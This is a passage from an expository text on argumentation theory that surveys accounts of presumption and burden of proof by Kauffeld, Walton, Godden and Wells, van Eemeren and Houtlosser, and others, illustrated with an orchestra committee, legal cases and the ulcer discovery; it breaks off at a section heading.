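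Kauffeld gives everyday cases in *The Ordinary Practice Of Presuming And Presumption With Special Attention To Veracity*. Undergraduates have to defend a position in their essays, though their teachers do not expect them to attack anything already presumed satisfactory. A committee may have to give reasons for its recommendations whether or not there is a presumption in favor of another policy. A police officer who doubts a confession can properly expect the suspect to prove it, although there is no clear presumption that the confession is false.

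These cases show that someone can have a burden of proof when the other side has no presumption. But a teacher assigned the essay and somebody else appointed the committee, so the cases don't show that speakers create their own burdens. Proposing and accusing are Kauffeld's better examples of speakers doing that.

### What a proposer owes

Suppose an amateur orchestra has lost its rehearsal room, and a committee has to find another. Ruth wants the committee to consider a church hall. The others have already sat through several bad ideas, so she first has to get them to listen.

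Ruth openly takes responsibility for giving good reasons and answering doubts when she says "I propose the church hall". The others could fairly blame her for wasting their evening if she had no reasons to offer. She knows this, so they can presume that she has given the idea some thought and that it may be worth a few minutes of their time. They agree to consider it, and when Omar asks whether the hall has heating, she has to answer.

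Ruth owes the committee an answer when someone raises a doubt, because she asked for its attention. If she withdraws the proposal, she no longer has to defend it.

Whately's reformer has to argue because there is a presumption against change. Ruth has to argue too, but by taking on that burden she gained a presumption in her favor, that her idea deserves a hearing. This may also explain why the teacher who preferred Math 217 did not owe her student an argument. He already wanted her help, so she did not have to promise him reasons to get his attention.

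### What an accuser owes

Kauffeld (1997) argues in *Presumptions and the Distribution of Argumentative Burdens in Acts of Proposing* that accusers take on their burdens differently from proposers and have different duties. Suppose Paul tells the committee that Nora, the treasurer, kept $400 of the ticket money. He hardly needs to ask for a hearing, because people listen to such a charge anyway. He demands an answer from Nora. She can admit the charge, deny it or explain where the money went, but if she says nothing, the others may think she is guilty.

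If the charge is false, Paul has seriously wronged Nora. He can fairly demand an answer only if he takes responsibility for backing up the charge. He owes this first to Nora, as soon as he accuses her. Ruth could wait for questions about the church hall, but Paul has to say which concert he means and how he knows that money is missing, or Nora has nothing definite to answer. He also cannot drop the charge as easily as Ruth could drop her proposal, because he should apologize if he has no evidence.

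According to Whately, an accused man can simply deny the charge because he is presumed innocent. On Kauffeld's account, Nora can do the same even if the committee has no rule about what to presume, because Paul is the one demanding an answer. But the committee cannot work out from this account how strong Paul's evidence has to be.

Paul might also try to avoid the burden by asking, with a glance at Nora, whether anyone has counted the ticket money lately. If someone objects, he can say that he has not accused anybody. Nora could fairly reply that he meant the others to suspect her and should say why. Her reply is good, but it relies on the harm he has done her, whether or not he has strictly made an accusation.

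### Expecting people to avoid blame

When the committee presumes that Ruth has thought about the church hall, it relies on her wish to avoid blame. Kauffeld thinks all ordinary presuming works this way. On his account, we presume something when we take it to be true because someone would have made it true rather than face resentment, criticism or punishment for failing to.

Kauffeld (2013), in *The epistemic relevance of social considerations in ordinary day-to-day presumptions*, divides the reasoning into three steps, which fit one of his earlier examples: a teacher's students are obliged to hand in their papers on time; they will do so rather than lose a full letter grade; so the papers will be on time.

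Not every conclusion about what people will do is a presumption in this sense. If we see a mail carrier walking up to the house with letters in hand, we can conclude without thinking about blame that the mail is about to arrive. Kauffeld also separates presuming from assuming. We assume something when we expect nobody to dispute it, so if somebody does, we have little to say in its defense. We call assumptions safe or risky, but we call presumptions weighty, because somebody else has a duty to make them true.

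Some presumptions are generally available, such as the presumption that adults will look after their own affairs. People create others deliberately. For example, someone who wants to borrow a valuable tool from strangers can leave a deposit, which gives the strangers a reason to presume that the borrower will return the tool.

The presumption that speakers are truthful also depends on what the speakers do. If an orchestra's conductor says that rehearsal starts at seven, she takes responsibility for having made a reasonable effort to get the time right. The players could blame her if she had lied or guessed, so they can presume that she is speaking truthfully and, in turn, that rehearsal starts at seven. People who propose or accuse take on this responsibility and also a duty to argue for what they say.

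A person who rejects the presumption of truthfulness does not automatically take on a burden of proof. In Kauffeld's example, Smith says he will be home by seven, and his wife replies, "No, you won't." If he presses her, she can say that she knows what she is talking about and refuse to discuss it. She may be unhelpful, but Kauffeld does not think she has failed in any duty to prove her point.

Kauffeld and Ullmann-Margalit are partly describing different things. Anne can presume in Ullmann-Margalit's sense that it will rain, but not in Kauffeld's, because nobody is to blame if it stays dry. Kauffeld's account fits many everyday uses of the word better, but it does not show that lawyers or theorists are wrong to use it for something else.

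Lewiński would explain the presumption of truthfulness by the principle of charity, but Kauffeld can also explain why our trust varies. We have more reason to believe a witness who has sworn an oath than a stranger telling a story in a bar, because the witness has more to lose by lying.

### The soldier who oversleeps

Godden and Walton object that presumptions of Kauffeld's kind persist despite evidence that should defeat them. They imagine a soldier who has a duty to raise the flag at dawn but tends to sleep in. He still has the duty however often he oversleeps, so on their reading of Kauffeld we are still entitled to presume that he will raise the flag, even though we do not expect him to. Such a presumption would not help us predict what will happen.

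Kauffeld replies that they left out the second step. The soldier's duty alone does not support a prediction. We also have to suppose that he will do his duty rather than face punishment, and his habit of sleeping in suggests that punishment does not worry him much. We can also predict directly from his record that the flag will probably not go up on time.

We can still presume that the lazy soldier *is to* raise the flag, meaning that it is his job. According to Kauffeld, this is a separate presumption about the commanding officer, who would not risk a rebuke by giving an improper order. The soldier's laziness is no evidence that the officer would do so.

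Kauffeld compares two reasons a visitor to a military base might have for expecting a ceremony at dawn. She may have seen one at every other base she has visited, or she may think that no base would risk censure by skipping it. If a companion tells her that this commander does not keep discipline and that the soldier on duty is lazy, she should become less confident, whichever reason she has.

This answers the objection, but it also means blame is often not worth considering separately. If we have watched the soldier for a year, we can learn most of what we need to know from his record. The risk of blame is more useful when we have no record, as with a stranger who leaves a deposit.

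In 2011 Godden allowed that a duty can support a prediction if we know that the person generally does what he ought to, or perhaps if the stakes are high enough. This is close to Kauffeld's second step. But Godden also asked why we ought to follow our ordinary ways of presuming, since our following them does not show that we should. Kauffeld answered that there is a presumption in favor of these practices until someone shows that they are seriously flawed. This sounds like Whately's presumption in favor of whatever already exists. It is hard to see how this presumption fits Kauffeld's own definition, because he does not say who would face blame if our ordinary practices turned out to be bad.

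Godden takes a more favorable view in *On the Normativity of Presumptions*, though he still has reservations. Most theorists first try to show that a presumption is justified, then hope that people who see the justification will feel bound by it. Sidgwick saw that outside a court they may not feel bound. On Godden's reading, Kauffeld works in the opposite direction. Kauffeld begins with obligations that people already feel, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, and uses the force of those obligations to explain why a presumption is reliable. For example, a larger deposit gives the borrower more to lose, so the lender has a better reason to expect the tool back.

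This is a partial answer to Sidgwick. No judge makes Ruth defend the church hall, but she wants the committee to listen to her now and in the future. The answer does not help much with someone who doesn't care what the others think. People can also blame the wrong person. If the players resent anyone who questions the conductor, the conductor's critics will feel strong pressure to prove their case, but that does not make the pressure fair. Godden himself points out that a superstition can bind the people who share it without being well founded.

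### When a group has to decide together

Ruth's committee began with a question and no proposals. Walton (2010), in *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, calls this kind of discussion a deliberation. The participants try to solve a shared problem, and everyone wins if they find a good solution. A persuasion dialogue, by contrast, starts with a claim to prove.

Walton argues that nobody should have a burden of proof when a deliberation opens. The members first exchange ideas, and may point out weaknesses in their own. The burden arises later, when someone advocates one idea as the best solution. The discussion then turns into a persuasion dialogue for a while, and that person has to defend the idea or may have to withdraw it. The group should choose the proposal with the strongest arguments behind it. (Walton's account of how burdens shift within a dialogue is more elaborate than this.)

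One of Walton's examples is a debate in Rhode Island over no-fault car insurance, under which drivers claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the accident. Supporters said it would lower premiums, while opponents said it would not and would make good drivers pay for bad ones. Walton imagines an exchange in which one side demands proof that premiums would fall, the other demands proof that they would not, and they end up arguing about who has to prove what. He resolves this by requiring each side to support whatever it advocates.

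Walton gives the existing system no special protection. Changing it would cost money, but he counts that as one more argument from bad consequences, to weigh with the others. Whately would let opponents of the change wait for its supporters to make a case, whereas Walton requires them to defend the old system if they want to keep it.

Walton holds to this even when a mistake could be very dangerous. In one of his cases, contaminated imports of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, had killed patients in the United States. At the time, the federal drug regulator had to show that an imported ingredient was unsafe. A member of a congressional committee wanted the importer to prove instead that it was safe. Supporters of the precautionary principle make a similar demand of anyone whose plans might do severe or irreversible harm.

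Walton would not place a heavier burden on the importer at the start. Someone who fears harm first has to produce at least a little evidence of it. The importer then has to show that the ingredient is safe, and how much evidence that takes depends on how serious and likely the harm is and what good the drug might do.

Walton's rule works well enough after patients have died, because their deaths are evidence, but less well for a new ingredient that nobody has tested. The importer can say that there is no evidence of harm, and it has little reason to look for any. People who want precaution are often worried about this situation, so the rule does not give them all they ask for.

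### Does a mere suggestion need a defense?

In later work, Walton and several co-authors separated proposing from recommending. To propose something is to suggest it as one possible course of action, while to recommend it is to say that the group should do it. They concluded that only people who recommend something have a burden of proof. On this view, a member who cannot defend a proposal does not have to withdraw it, because new information may later show that it was a good idea.

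Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, agree that a deliberation usually opens with nobody defending a position, but deny that people can therefore propose whatever they like. They imagine a group at a conference in East Lansing, Michigan, deciding where to have dinner. When John proposes the Hard Rock Cafe, the others take it as a joke, since the nearest one is in Chicago. The others could find this funny, or object to it if John meant it, only if they expected proposals to be at least possible to carry out.

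Godden and Wells distinguish four ways in which a proposal has to be possible. The orchestra's committee, which can spend $200 a month and needs room for all 40 players, might hear a proposal that fails each of them:

- It has to be possible in the world as it is. Omar proposes the old cinema, but the city demolished it in May.
- It has to be permissible. Omar then proposes the school gym, but the school does not rent to outside groups.
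- It has to solve the problem. Paul offers his living room, which has space for 12 players.
- The group has to have the means to do it. Lena mentions a recording studio that costs $350 a month.

Suppose Nora now recalls that the school makes an exception for groups that include its own pupils, and three of the players are pupils there. The gym is then possible, but this doesn't show that Omar was right to propose it. If he knew about the school's rule and had no answer to it, Godden and Wells would still criticize him for proposing the gym without saying so.

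Lena can avoid this criticism by saying, "If we could find another $150 a month, we could use the studio." She has admitted the problem, so her proposal is responsible even if nobody finds the money. Godden and Wells apply the same point to wild ideas, which can help a group think. People may suggest them as long as they do not present them as practical.

The burden of recommending is heavier. Godden and Wells write a burden of proof as a list of three things: the person who has it, what that person has put forward, and the standard it has to meet. If Φ stands for using the church hall, Ruth's burdens are:

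- as a proposer: ⟨Ruth, "We could do Φ", ◇Φ⟩
- as a recommender: ⟨Ruth, "We should do Φ", □Φ⟩

Here ◇Φ means that using the hall is possible in all four ways, and □Φ means that the committee ought to use it. Suppose the hall costs $180 a month and the gym costs $100. The gym's lower price is no objection to Ruth's proposal, because the committee could still choose the hall, but it is an objection to her recommendation, and she has to answer it, perhaps by pointing out that the hall has a piano. She also cannot recommend the hall while admitting that the orchestra cannot use it, so anyone who recommends something takes on the proposer's burden too.

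Godden and Wells are right that people criticize proposals on these grounds, but their criticism of Omar may be a little harsh, because Nora might never have mentioned the exception if he had kept quiet about the gym. Still, he could have got the same help by saying, "I know the school has a rule, but what about the gym?" Meeting the burden would have taken him only a few extra words, so it is not much to ask.

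They also have a good answer to the idea that people should not have to withdraw proposals they cannot defend. Omar can withdraw the gym and propose it again if new information turns up. If the gym stays on the list, the others may rely on it and stop looking for rooms they could actually use.

Kauffeld seems to ask more of a proposer than Godden and Wells do, since his proposer promises good reasons for the idea, not just an assurance that it is possible. Much of this difference comes from how they use the word "proposal". Godden and Wells note that other writers often call a recommendation a proposal. When Ruth first asked for a hearing, she probably meant that the church hall was a good choice. It is more useful for the committee to ask how much she has claimed for the hall.

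Suppose Ruth recommends the hall, Lena recommends the gym, and their arguments are equally strong. Whately's presumption in favor of existing arrangements doesn't apply, because the orchestra has no rehearsal room to keep. Walton would have the committee choose the better-supported proposal, but neither is better supported. Each woman has to defend her own recommendation, and neither burden determines who should go first. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser address this problem by extending Kauffeld's account to disputes in which both sides have something to defend.

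## Who must defend what when two sides hold opposite views

Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser worked within pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst founded in Amsterdam in the early 1980s. The theory describes an ideal discussion in which two people try to resolve a disagreement by testing a claim against criticism. Moves in the discussion are reasonable if they help resolve the disagreement this way and fallacious if they hinder it.

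The ideal discussion has four stages. In the confrontation stage, one person puts forward a standpoint and the other doubts or denies it. In the opening stage, they agree on who will defend what, and on which facts and rules they both accept. In the argumentation stage, the defender gives reasons and the critic questions them. In the concluding stage, they decide together whether the defender has succeeded. Real committees rarely keep to this order, but the stages help show where a discussion went wrong. If two people argue for an hour and then find they never agreed on the budget, they skipped part of the opening stage.

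The burden of proof also belongs to the opening stage. Anyone who has put forward a standpoint has to defend it if asked, until they have answered every relevant critical question or withdrawn the standpoint. In practice, nobody has to repeat a defense that has already succeeded against the same critic on the same premises, or start one that would be pointless because the two people cannot find any premises in common.

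Asking a critical question, however serious, creates no burden of proof. So if Omar only asks whether the church hall is warm enough, he and Ruth have a non-mixed difference of opinion, and only Ruth has to argue. Lena, however, recommends the gym. Because the orchestra needs only one room, she is also committed to the view that it should not use the hall. She and Ruth therefore have a mixed difference of opinion, and each has a burden of proof.

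People in a mixed dispute often argue about which of them has the burden of proof, when both do. Feteris (2010), in *The Allocation of the Burden of Proof in Mixed Disputes*, explains that they confuse the question of who must defend their view first with the question of who must defend one at all. The mistake matters because the gym may still be worse than the hall even if Ruth's defense of the hall fails.

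### Seven turns about who goes first

*A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2002) sets out the moves available to two people who each want the other to defend their view first. Ruth and Lena could go through them as follows.

In turn 1, Ruth asks Lena to defend her view that the hall is the wrong choice. Lena refuses in turn 2, and Ruth asks why in turn 3. In turn 4, Lena challenges Ruth to show that the hall is the right choice. In turn 5, Ruth can agree to begin, which solves the problem, or refuse. If she refuses, Lena asks why in turn 6. Ruth cannot send the challenge back to Lena in turn 7 because, as van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2004) explain in a Dutch version of the paper, she would only be repeating turn 1. To move the conversation forward, she has to open a discussion about who should go first.

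This keeps Ruth and Lena from endlessly demanding proof of each other. It also makes Ruth responsible for raising the question of order, because she issued the first challenge. That seems a little stricter than necessary, since Lena could have raised it herself in turn 2 by saying, "I'll defend my view after you defend yours." Van Eemeren and Houtlosser think the order becomes an issue only after Lena has returned the challenge.

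The seven turns show when the question of order arises but do not settle it. To explain what remains unsettled, van Eemeren and Houtlosser borrow the idea of a burden of initiative from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* appeared in 1970. The person with this burden has to defend a standpoint at the current point in the discussion. Ruth and Lena both have to defend their standpoints eventually, but only one of them can have the burden of initiative at a time.

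They describe this as another way of making Rescher's distinction between the initiating burden and the burden of reply. The match is loose, because only the proponent in Rescher's disputation has a thesis to establish, whereas Ruth and Lena each have one.

Hamblin would place the burden of proof on whoever made the questioned statement. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser find this too simple, because one standpoint may be much quicker to defend than the other. They discuss a principle of fairness, under which the easier defense comes first. If Omar says there are mice in the hall and Ruth says there are none, Omar should begin, because he needs to produce only one mouse, while Ruth would have to search the whole hall. Civil law makes a similar allowance, since it is often harder to prove that something did not happen than that it did.

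The principle of fairness works well in the mice example, but it is less useful to Ruth and Lena. Lena can quickly show that the gym is cheaper, but that is only part of her case, and she may not accept that her defense is the easier one. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser admit that the principle helps only if both parties agree to apply it.

### The vase and the train

In a court or a parliament, people can follow any rules about who speaks first. For ordinary conversation, van Eemeren and Houtlosser look for an answer in what the two people already accept, and they compare two short dialogues.

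In one example, the owner of a broken purple vase tells a man that he dropped it. He denies it, and is astonished when she tells him to convince her. In the other, a man mentions that Jan is leaving for Warsaw tomorrow at ten. His friend doubts this, and the man asks whether it isn't so. The friend answers that, as far as he knows, the train leaves at 9:20.

Both disputes are mixed, and in both the person who spoke first expects the other to argue first. This seems unfair in the vase dispute but natural in the train dispute, where it would be odd for the friend to insist on proof of the ten o'clock departure before saying why he doubted it.

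Van Eemeren and Houtlosser explain the difference by a presumption that what people say is acceptable to their listeners. Speakers are supposed to say only what their listeners can accept, and listeners rely on them to do so, much as we rely on drivers to stop at a red light. The presumption lasts as long as a remark fits the pragmatic status quo, meaning the premises, open or tacit, that the speaker and listener share and that define their relationship.

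A remark about a train usually fits the pragmatic status quo, but an accusation does not, because it conflicts with what the accused person took the relationship to be. Proposals can also conflict with what a listener expected, so the account extends Kauffeld's treatment of proposing and accusing to other speech acts. Promises generally fit the status quo, while requests often disturb it. Informing someone of a fact adds to what the two already accept, but a speaker who makes a claim is usually asking the listener to change his mind.

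The owner of the vase therefore has to defend her accusation, and do so first. The man who said the train leaves at ten also has to defend his claim, but not yet. His friend disturbed the pragmatic status quo by objecting, so the friend should first give his reason for thinking the train leaves at 9:20. Once the friend has done so, the man must defend his own claim.

This status quo includes only what the two parties had accepted, so it is much narrower than Whately's and often easier to establish. In the dispute over purgatory, a reformer who denies the doctrine to a devout Catholic friend is challenging something they had both accepted, so he should argue his case first.

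It is less helpful when the parties knew all along that they disagreed. According to van Eemeren and Houtlosser, a speaker who expects opposition has no presumption to rely on, and the parties defend their standpoints in the order they put them forward. If Ruth recommended the hall knowing that Lena would object, Ruth must defend it first. This is close to Cronkhite's rule and gives people the same reason to wait for someone else to speak. But Lena gains less by waiting than she would under Cronkhite's rule, because she must still defend the gym afterward.

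People can also disagree about which views they share. Paul might say he was only informing the committee that Nora kept $400. If the committee had always treated Nora, its treasurer, as honest, he has plainly disturbed the pragmatic status quo. If half the members already suspected her, it is harder to say what the committee as a whole accepted.

### Evading the burden and shifting it

Someone who does not want to defend a standpoint can evade the burden of proof or shift it to somebody else. Pragma-dialecticians treat both as fallacies.

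One way to evade the burden of proof is to present the standpoint as obvious, with a phrase such as "It goes without saying." Another is to vouch for it personally. *The Opening Stage* (2009), by van Eemeren, Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels, cites a soccer coach who told a newspaper, "I guarantee you," before predicting that his old club would run out of young talent. A speaker can also word a standpoint so that no evidence counts against it. If someone says that men are hunters by nature and you mention a gentle uncle, the speaker can answer that your uncle is not a real man.

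A speaker shifts the burden of proof by making a claim and then telling a doubter to prove the opposite. In 1981 a former Dutch minister said he suspected squatters and anti-nuclear protesters of paying for their actions with money from bank robberies. He added that he could not prove it and that it was not his responsibility to find out. The Dutch television license office did something similar when it wrote to households that had not paid the fee. It suggested that they probably owned a television, since nearly everybody did, and enclosed a form for them to fill in if they did not. *The Opening Stage* notes that a speaker who shifts the burden treats the doubter as if he had taken a standpoint. This turns a non-mixed dispute into a mixed one without the doubter's consent.

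The opposite trick is to treat a mixed dispute as non-mixed by disguising a denial as mere doubt. Lena may properly say at the outset that she has no view about the hall and only wants to hear Ruth's reasons. But if she then urges the committee to cross the hall off its list, she has taken a standpoint and must defend it, even if she says she was only asking.

An opposing view is hard to distinguish from mere doubt when doubt alone is enough to get someone what he wants. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here*, an experimental study, includes a dispute between Eric, who wants to raise a speed limit from 120 to 150 kilometers an hour, and Peter, who wants to keep it at 120. Eric asks why it should stay at 120, and Peter replies that Eric should explain why it should be 150. Pragma-dialecticians can agree with Peter if he means only that Eric should go first, but they will say he is evading the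 burden of proof if he means that he never has to defend the present limit.

Whately would give Peter the presumption, because the limit he defends already exists. Feteris objects that this rule burdens the two sides unequally, because Eric has to show both that the present limit is unsatisfactory and that his own is better, while Peter has to show nothing. She adds that when both parties recognize a status quo, there will probably be only one standpoint, since people seldom assert what everyone already accepts. That is plausible for beliefs but less so for policies, since Eric and Peter both know that the limit is 120 and still disagree about whether it should be.

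Peter could avoid the charge of evasion by saying that he merely doubts the case for 150. He would then have nothing to defend, and the limit would stay at 120, as he wants, unless Eric successfully defended 150. The pragma-dialectical rule would only prevent Peter from claiming to have shown that 120 is best.

Ordinary people seem to dislike attempts to avoid the burden of proof, though they partly share Whately's view. In *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2002) had 70 Dutch high school students rate 32 short dialogues from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). The students found it unreasonable to refuse to defend one's side of a mixed dispute, but less so when the person refusing sided with an accepted opinion or an existing policy. They found refusing to prove one's innocence as reasonable as ordinary sound moves, which averaged about 5.7.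 *The Opening Stage* reports experiments on non-mixed disputes, in which 39 students rated shifting the burden 2.37 on average, against 4.51 for sound moves, and 32 students rated calling a standpoint self-evident 3.04, against 4.68.

### Must both sides always argue?

The theorists, like the students, make an exception for an accused person. In *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here*, Anita tells Robert to prove that he has not cheated on her. Robert has denied it, so he has a standpoint, and by the general rule he should have to defend it. But he could hardly prove such a thing, so van Eemeren and his colleagues require him only to answer whatever evidence Anita brings. This goes further than letting her speak first, because he never has to argue if she brings no evidence.

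Courts make many exceptions of this kind. Feteris describes how Dutch civil law divides the work when, say, a man cuts down a tree and it falls on his neighbor's greenhouse. The neighbor has to prove that the man acted unlawfully, that this caused the damage and that he was at fault. If the man replies that the neighbor was also at fault, perhaps because she had untied a rope that was guiding the tree, he has to prove that himself. Feteris writes rules of this kind as

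If p and q and r (and not-s), then the legal consequence follows.

Here p, q and r are the three things the neighbor has to prove, and s is the exception, which she does not have to disprove. If the man never comes to court, the judge can rule for her once she has proved p, q and r.

The man can also simply deny that he was at fault. That makes the dispute mixed, but he doesn't have to prove that he was careful, because the burden of proving fault is on the neighbor. The law therefore divides the burden of proof less evenly than the pragma-dialectical rule does. Feteris reconciles the two by allowing the parties to agree, for efficiency, that only one will defend a standpoint and that the outcome will depend on that defense. In court, the law makes this arrangement for them.

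The law has to place the burden of proof on one side, because a court needs a result even if both sides argue badly. Suppose Ruth and Lena recommend different rooms to a committee and both fail to defend their recommendations. The committee cannot work out which room to rent from the rule that each has a burden of proof. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser count it as a fallacy to conclude that one standpoint is right because the defense of its opposite failed, but they allow that this may be the only justified way to proceed when people must decide or act at once. The committee could then use a default, but it would still need a way to find one.

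Feteris thinks everyday arguers can borrow the distinction between conditions and exceptions. Ruth might argue that the hall will suit the orchestra because a choir is happy there. She should be ready to show that the choir is happy and that its needs are similar to the orchestra's. Lena would have to raise and support any special objection, such as that the parish does not allow drums.

Somebody still has to decide which points are conditions and which are exceptions, and the subject of a point does not always settle this. In England and some American states, a defendant who claims the plaintiff was also negligent has to prove it, while in other states the plaintiff has to prove she was not. A legislature or a court can choose between these rules, but Ruth and Lena would have to agree on one, which may be no easier than agreeing on who should go first.

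Courts also move the burden when one side has better access to the facts. If a scaffold falls on a pedestrian, she may have no way to find out what went wrong. American courts let a jury infer that the company controlling the scaffold was negligent, because scaffolds do not normally fall when people take reasonable care. The company then has to answer that inference. A judge who applies this rule is not shifting the burden fallaciously, because the rule predates the dispute and neither party made it up.

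### When the aim is only to find the truth

Some disputes require a decision, as when a pedestrian needs a verdict or an orchestra needs a room. People who only want to know what is true can leave a question open, so they may have less reason to give one side a heavier burden of proof. Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that uneven burdens are legitimate only when they serve the aim of a discussion, and that they rarely serve the aim of finding the truth.

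They think law misleads people about this because courts care about other things more than truth. A New Zealand court dismissed a marijuana possession charge against Chris Fowlie, although the police had found the drug in his pocket, because the search was illegal and the judge excluded the evidence. The court was protecting people from unreasonable searches, but a scientist who ignored such good evidence would be doing a bad job.

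Dare and Kingsbury's main example from science is the cause of stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s doctors blamed excess acid. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence that linked ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. One of Marshall's studies found it in every participant with a duodenal ulcer, but his report was one of eight, out of 67, that the Australian Gastroenterology Society turned down for its annual meeting. A double-blind trial in 1988 supported the bacterial theory, yet the U.S. National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury say doctors had treated the acid theory as a default and put too heavy a burden of proof on its rival.

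Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2013), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, agree with part of this. Like Kauffeld, they separate having evidence from producing it. They call the duty to have enough evidence for a view an attitudinal burden, and the duty to present that evidence a dialectical burden.

Aijaz and colleagues argue that if truth is the only aim, attitudinal burdens are always even. Evidence that raises the probability of a claim from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the probability of its denial from 0.3 to 0.2, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. This does not quite establish that the burdens are even, since someone could still demand a probability of 0.9 before accepting the claim and only 0.6 before accepting its denial. But it is hard to see what would justify those different standards if neither mistake were worse than the other. When one mistake is worse,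 such as trusting an unsafe ladder, Aijaz and colleagues accept that the attitudinal burden is uneven.

Dialectical burdens can be unequal even when the only aim is to find the truth, because people have limited time. If a stranger says his name is Chris, demanding proof would usually waste time. If a man says the Crimean War never happened, he should argue first. He can dismiss any document as a forgery, so trying to refute him is unlikely to teach anyone anything, while asking for his reasons might. When one person has the evidence at hand, as taxpayers have their own income records, it is quicker for that person to produce it.

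These are rules of thumb, and Aijaz and colleagues give exceptions. If a sensational rumor is spreading fast, it may be better to rebut it at once than to wait for the people spreading it to defend it.

The philosopher Michael Rescorla describes such cases differently. If a guest at a party refuses to prove that his name is Michael, Rescorla thinks the guest is declining to enter an argument, as he might decline a game of chess. This leaves open whether he would have had a burden of proof in that argument. Aijaz and colleagues reply that when a group is trying to find out something else, it makes little difference whether we say that he has no significant burden or that nobody is arguing about his name. This seems right for the party, where the guests want to get on with their conversation.

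Who bears the burden of proof depends on who is trying to reach agreement. The pianist Edward Steuermann once met a man who had written an essay to prove that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did so himself, and the man told him he was lying. Onlookers who want to know whether it is possible can take Steuermann's word for it, because he is an authority on his own playing. But if he and the man want to reach agreement with each other, Steuermann has to offer some evidence, which he could easily do by playing if there were a piano in the room. Aijaz and colleagues point out that pragma-dialecticians always assume the two sides are trying to reach agreement with each other, which is why they assign a burden of proof to everyone who takes a standpoint.

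The distinction between having evidence and presenting it also clarifies the ulcer case. Other doctors could fairly ask Marshall and Warren to present their evidence first, because the case for acid was already familiar. But they had no good reason to hold the bacterial theory to a higher standard than the acid theory, and once they had seen Marshall's results, it was their turn to answer.

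## Walton's burdens that shift during a dialogue

Once Marshall had shown other doctors his results, they had to answer him, although he still had to prove his new theory. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton explains situations like this by distinguishing two levels of burden. A global burden holds for a whole discussion, while a local burden comes from a single move in it, such as making a claim or asking a question.

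In *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, Walton (2011) gives an example in which Alfred says that Bob stole Kathy's garden rake and Dana says that he did not. This dispute has everything that Walton required of a reasoned dialogue in 1988. Two sides take turns making moves, and each has a set of commitments, the propositions that person counts as having accepted. Rules determine how each move changes the commitments, so Alfred takes one on by asserting something and may later withdraw it. The dialogue also has a goal, which here is for each side to persuade the other. To persuade Dana, Alfred has to reason from premises that Dana accepts.

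In the same paper, Walton defined burden of proof as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. This definition covers both who has to argue and how strong their argument must be.

### What sets the global burden

Alfred and Dana each have a global burden of proof because Alfred claims that Bob is a thief and Dana claims that he is not. If Dana merely doubted Alfred's claim, only Alfred would have a global burden. Walton thinks that without a global burden, an argument about a controversial issue could go on forever, because nobody could say when either side had done enough to prove its case.

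Walton lists three things besides the theses that influence the global burden. The first is the rules of the dialogue, especially those about which commitments a person has to defend. The second is how plausible each thesis is at the start. If everyone knows that Bob has stolen garden tools before, Dana has more to overcome. The third is any special presumption that the setting requires, and Walton's main example is safety.

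A doctor in an emergency who cannot tell whether a patient's life is in danger should presume that it is, provided the drawbacks of treatment are acceptable. Walton calls this principle tutiorism, the policy of taking the safer, known course when a situation is both risky and uncertain. For the same reason, someone who picks up a gun should treat it as loaded until they have checked.

Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, adds a case from a flight home from Chicago. After some turbulence had passed, the pilot told the passengers to fasten their seat belts again. He said he had no evidence of more turbulence but preferred to err on the side of safety. Walton grants that the chance of turbulence may have been so low that weighing probabilities and consequences would have favored leaving the passengers alone. He thinks the presumption of safety is still enough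 to justify the pilot's instruction.

This reasoning goes too far, because there is always some chance of turbulence and so the passengers should never unfasten their belts. The pilot later told them that they could, probably because he thought the risk had become too small to justify the nuisance. Walton wanted to avoid this kind of weighing. But he sensibly limits the doctor's presumption by asking whether the drawbacks are acceptable, and the pilot's presumption needs a limit too.

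Bodlović objects to the same example for a different reason. A presumption should be rebuttable by contrary evidence, but the pilot already had all the available evidence and presumed turbulence even though none of it suggested turbulence. Bodlović therefore doubts that any evidence could rebut the presumption. But another 20 minutes of smooth flying would be new evidence, and something did lead the pilot to give up the presumption.

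### Winning by gaining the most

When one thesis starts out much more plausible than the other, its defender might win with very little argument. Walton found a way to correct for this in the format of *The Great Debate*, a Canadian television program. The audience voted before and after the two speakers argued, and the speaker whose side had gained votes won. Walton calls this kind of contest a Pierre Berton dispute, after the program's host.

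Suppose the proponent's thesis goes from a plausibility of x to y, and the respondent's goes from u to z. The proponent wins if

y − x > z − u,

and the respondent wins if z − u is greater. Walton counts a loss as a gain of zero.

In an invented example, the proponent argues that a town should close its main street to cars, and each side's share of the audience represents its plausibility. At the start, 20 percent are for closing the street, 60 percent are against it and 20 percent are undecided. At the end, 35 percent are for and 65 percent are against. The proponent has gained 15 points and the respondent 5, so the proponent wins under the rule, although almost two thirds of the audience still disagree with her.

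If the final vote had been 30 to 70, each side would have gained 10 points and the debate would have been tied. Suppose instead that nobody joined the proponent, but 10 percent of the audience moved from "against" to "undecided". By plain subtraction, the proponent would win by 0 to −10. By Walton's convention, both speakers score zero and neither has met the burden of proof. This seems right, because each speaker had to make a thesis more plausible to the audience, and neither did.

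The rule is a reasonable way to judge who argued better. It removes the advantage that Whately gave to prevailing opinion and Rescher gave to the more plausible claim. It may remove too much, though, since a speaker who starts with 95 percent of the audience can gain only 5 points. It also doesn't determine what the town should do. A council that followed it would close the street against the wishes of 65 percent of the audience, and would have no default if the debate were tied. When the two theses start out about equally plausible, Walton considers a simpler rule, under which the thesis that is more plausible at the end wins.

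### A running record of local burdens

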